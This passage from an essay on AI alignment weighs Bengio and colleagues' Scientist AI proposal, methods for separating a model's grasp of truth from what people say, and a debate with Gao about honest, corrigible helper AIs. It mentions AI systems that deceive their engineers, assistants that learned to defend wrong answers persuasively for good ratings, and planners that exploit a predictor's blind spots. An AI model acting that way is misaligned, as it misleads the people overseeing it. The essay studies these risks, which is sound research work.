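The proposal depends on whether "this is an oak" comes to mean that the tree is an oak or only that it looks like one. The hidden variable that an engineer named "tree" had the same ambiguity. Bengio and colleagues expect measurements and proofs to anchor the meaning of factual statements. They also expect facts to be better explanations than opinions, because one fact can account for what many sources say. The grammar of the language should then extend the distinction between fact and opinion to subjects without measurements. They call these expectations premises that experiments would have to confirm. They also have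 no finished algorithm for contextualisation, and the Predictor would not start from an existing language model.

The anchoring will probably work best for trees, which people can cut open, and worst for values. Bengio and colleagues record contested claims, such as "torture is wrong", as things people have said, and they don't promise that the AI will converge on moral truth. A Scientist AI might therefore distinguish h from c for physical objects but leave open what "good" refers to.

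The Predictor should also give consistent answers. If there is a 58% chance that the object is a replica, and 90% of replicas go soft in the rain but trees never do, then the chance that it will go soft should be about 52%, whether one asks for it directly or calculates it from these figures. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether today's leading language models are this consistent, without being trained for it, when they must infer the hidden fact from evidence. But a model that took "tree" to mean "looks like a tree" could also be consistent.

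Whether the learned concept can be fooled by a search is partly a separate question. The training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so it doesn't push the Predictor to search for predictions that please people. Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss, multiplied by the factor by which training could raise that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers are small but don't measure them.

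The proof covers harm that requires many coordinated errors, but not ordinary mistakes from lack of data or the safety of agents that engineers build on top of the Predictor. If such an agent compared enough plans by their predicted harm, it could find the ones whose harm the Predictor underestimates. Bengio and colleagues also accept that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since the network might encode beliefs that it cannot express as statements.

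### Removing what people say

Engineers could also try temporarily removing a model's concepts of what people say, as suggested earlier. In the tree example, the true concept would then remain the easiest way to explain the labels until there were thousands of them, rather than about a hundred.

Truth and popular belief are hard to separate because they mostly coincide. If they agree on 980 of 1,000 statements, an engineer who deletes whatever the model uses to tell popular claims from unpopular ones will also delete most of what it uses to tell true claims from false ones. To tell popular belief apart from truth, she would need the 20 statements where popular belief is wrong, and she can only use the misconceptions she knows about. The model would still have a concept of what people like her say, which would include her own mistakes.

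The method would work best if the model predicts people by working out the truth and then adding their typical errors, roughly as the chess model Maia-2 seems to do for beginners. She could then remove the errors and leave the truth. If the model has separate concepts for the opinions of many groups, she would have to find them all, because any she missed could fit the labels better than the truth does.

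Canavan and colleagues looked for prominent concepts without using labels, and excluded the irrelevant ones using easy questions with known answers. They also combined many probes, hoping that at least one tracked the truth. Both methods sometimes helped, but neither was reliable.

### A helper that is good enough

The most modest reply to Gao does not need the idealised concept. A commenter on *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* suggests aiming for an AI that is honest and *corrigible* (it lets people correct it), then using it to help build a successor. Such an AI could rely on the ordinary human concepts of honesty and correction, even though they are flawed, as long as it did not optimise very hard.

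Gao finds this plausible. He says he was thinking of the limit of really superhuman systems. The commenter also asks whether an AI that pursued people's actual values would drift any further from the ideal than human society would by itself. Gao replies that people would endorse some kinds of drift and not others, and that he worries more about an AI that fills the universe with pictures of smiling people. He thinks it even more likely that engineers would fail to aim the AI at any human concept, and that it would use its knowledge of human concepts to deceive them.

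The earlier example supports the modest reply. An AI that compares 10 plans there has about a 0.1% chance of choosing a fake, and people can inspect all 10. They can also correct any mistakes they notice. The AI could help its users study replicas, and so improve the rule they use to judge its work.

But ordinary training may already optimise too hard. The assistants that learned to defend wrong answers more convincingly were far from superhuman. Wentworth thinks even mild pressure to get good ratings from people has visible downsides. He compares it to the modern economy, which has made most people well off but not very happy.

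The limit on optimisation also has to cover the combined search of everyone who uses the helper. If a thousand people each compare a hundred plans, about ten will choose a fake. If the rest then copy whichever plan looks most impressive, nearly everyone ends up with a fake, even though each person compared only a hundred plans.
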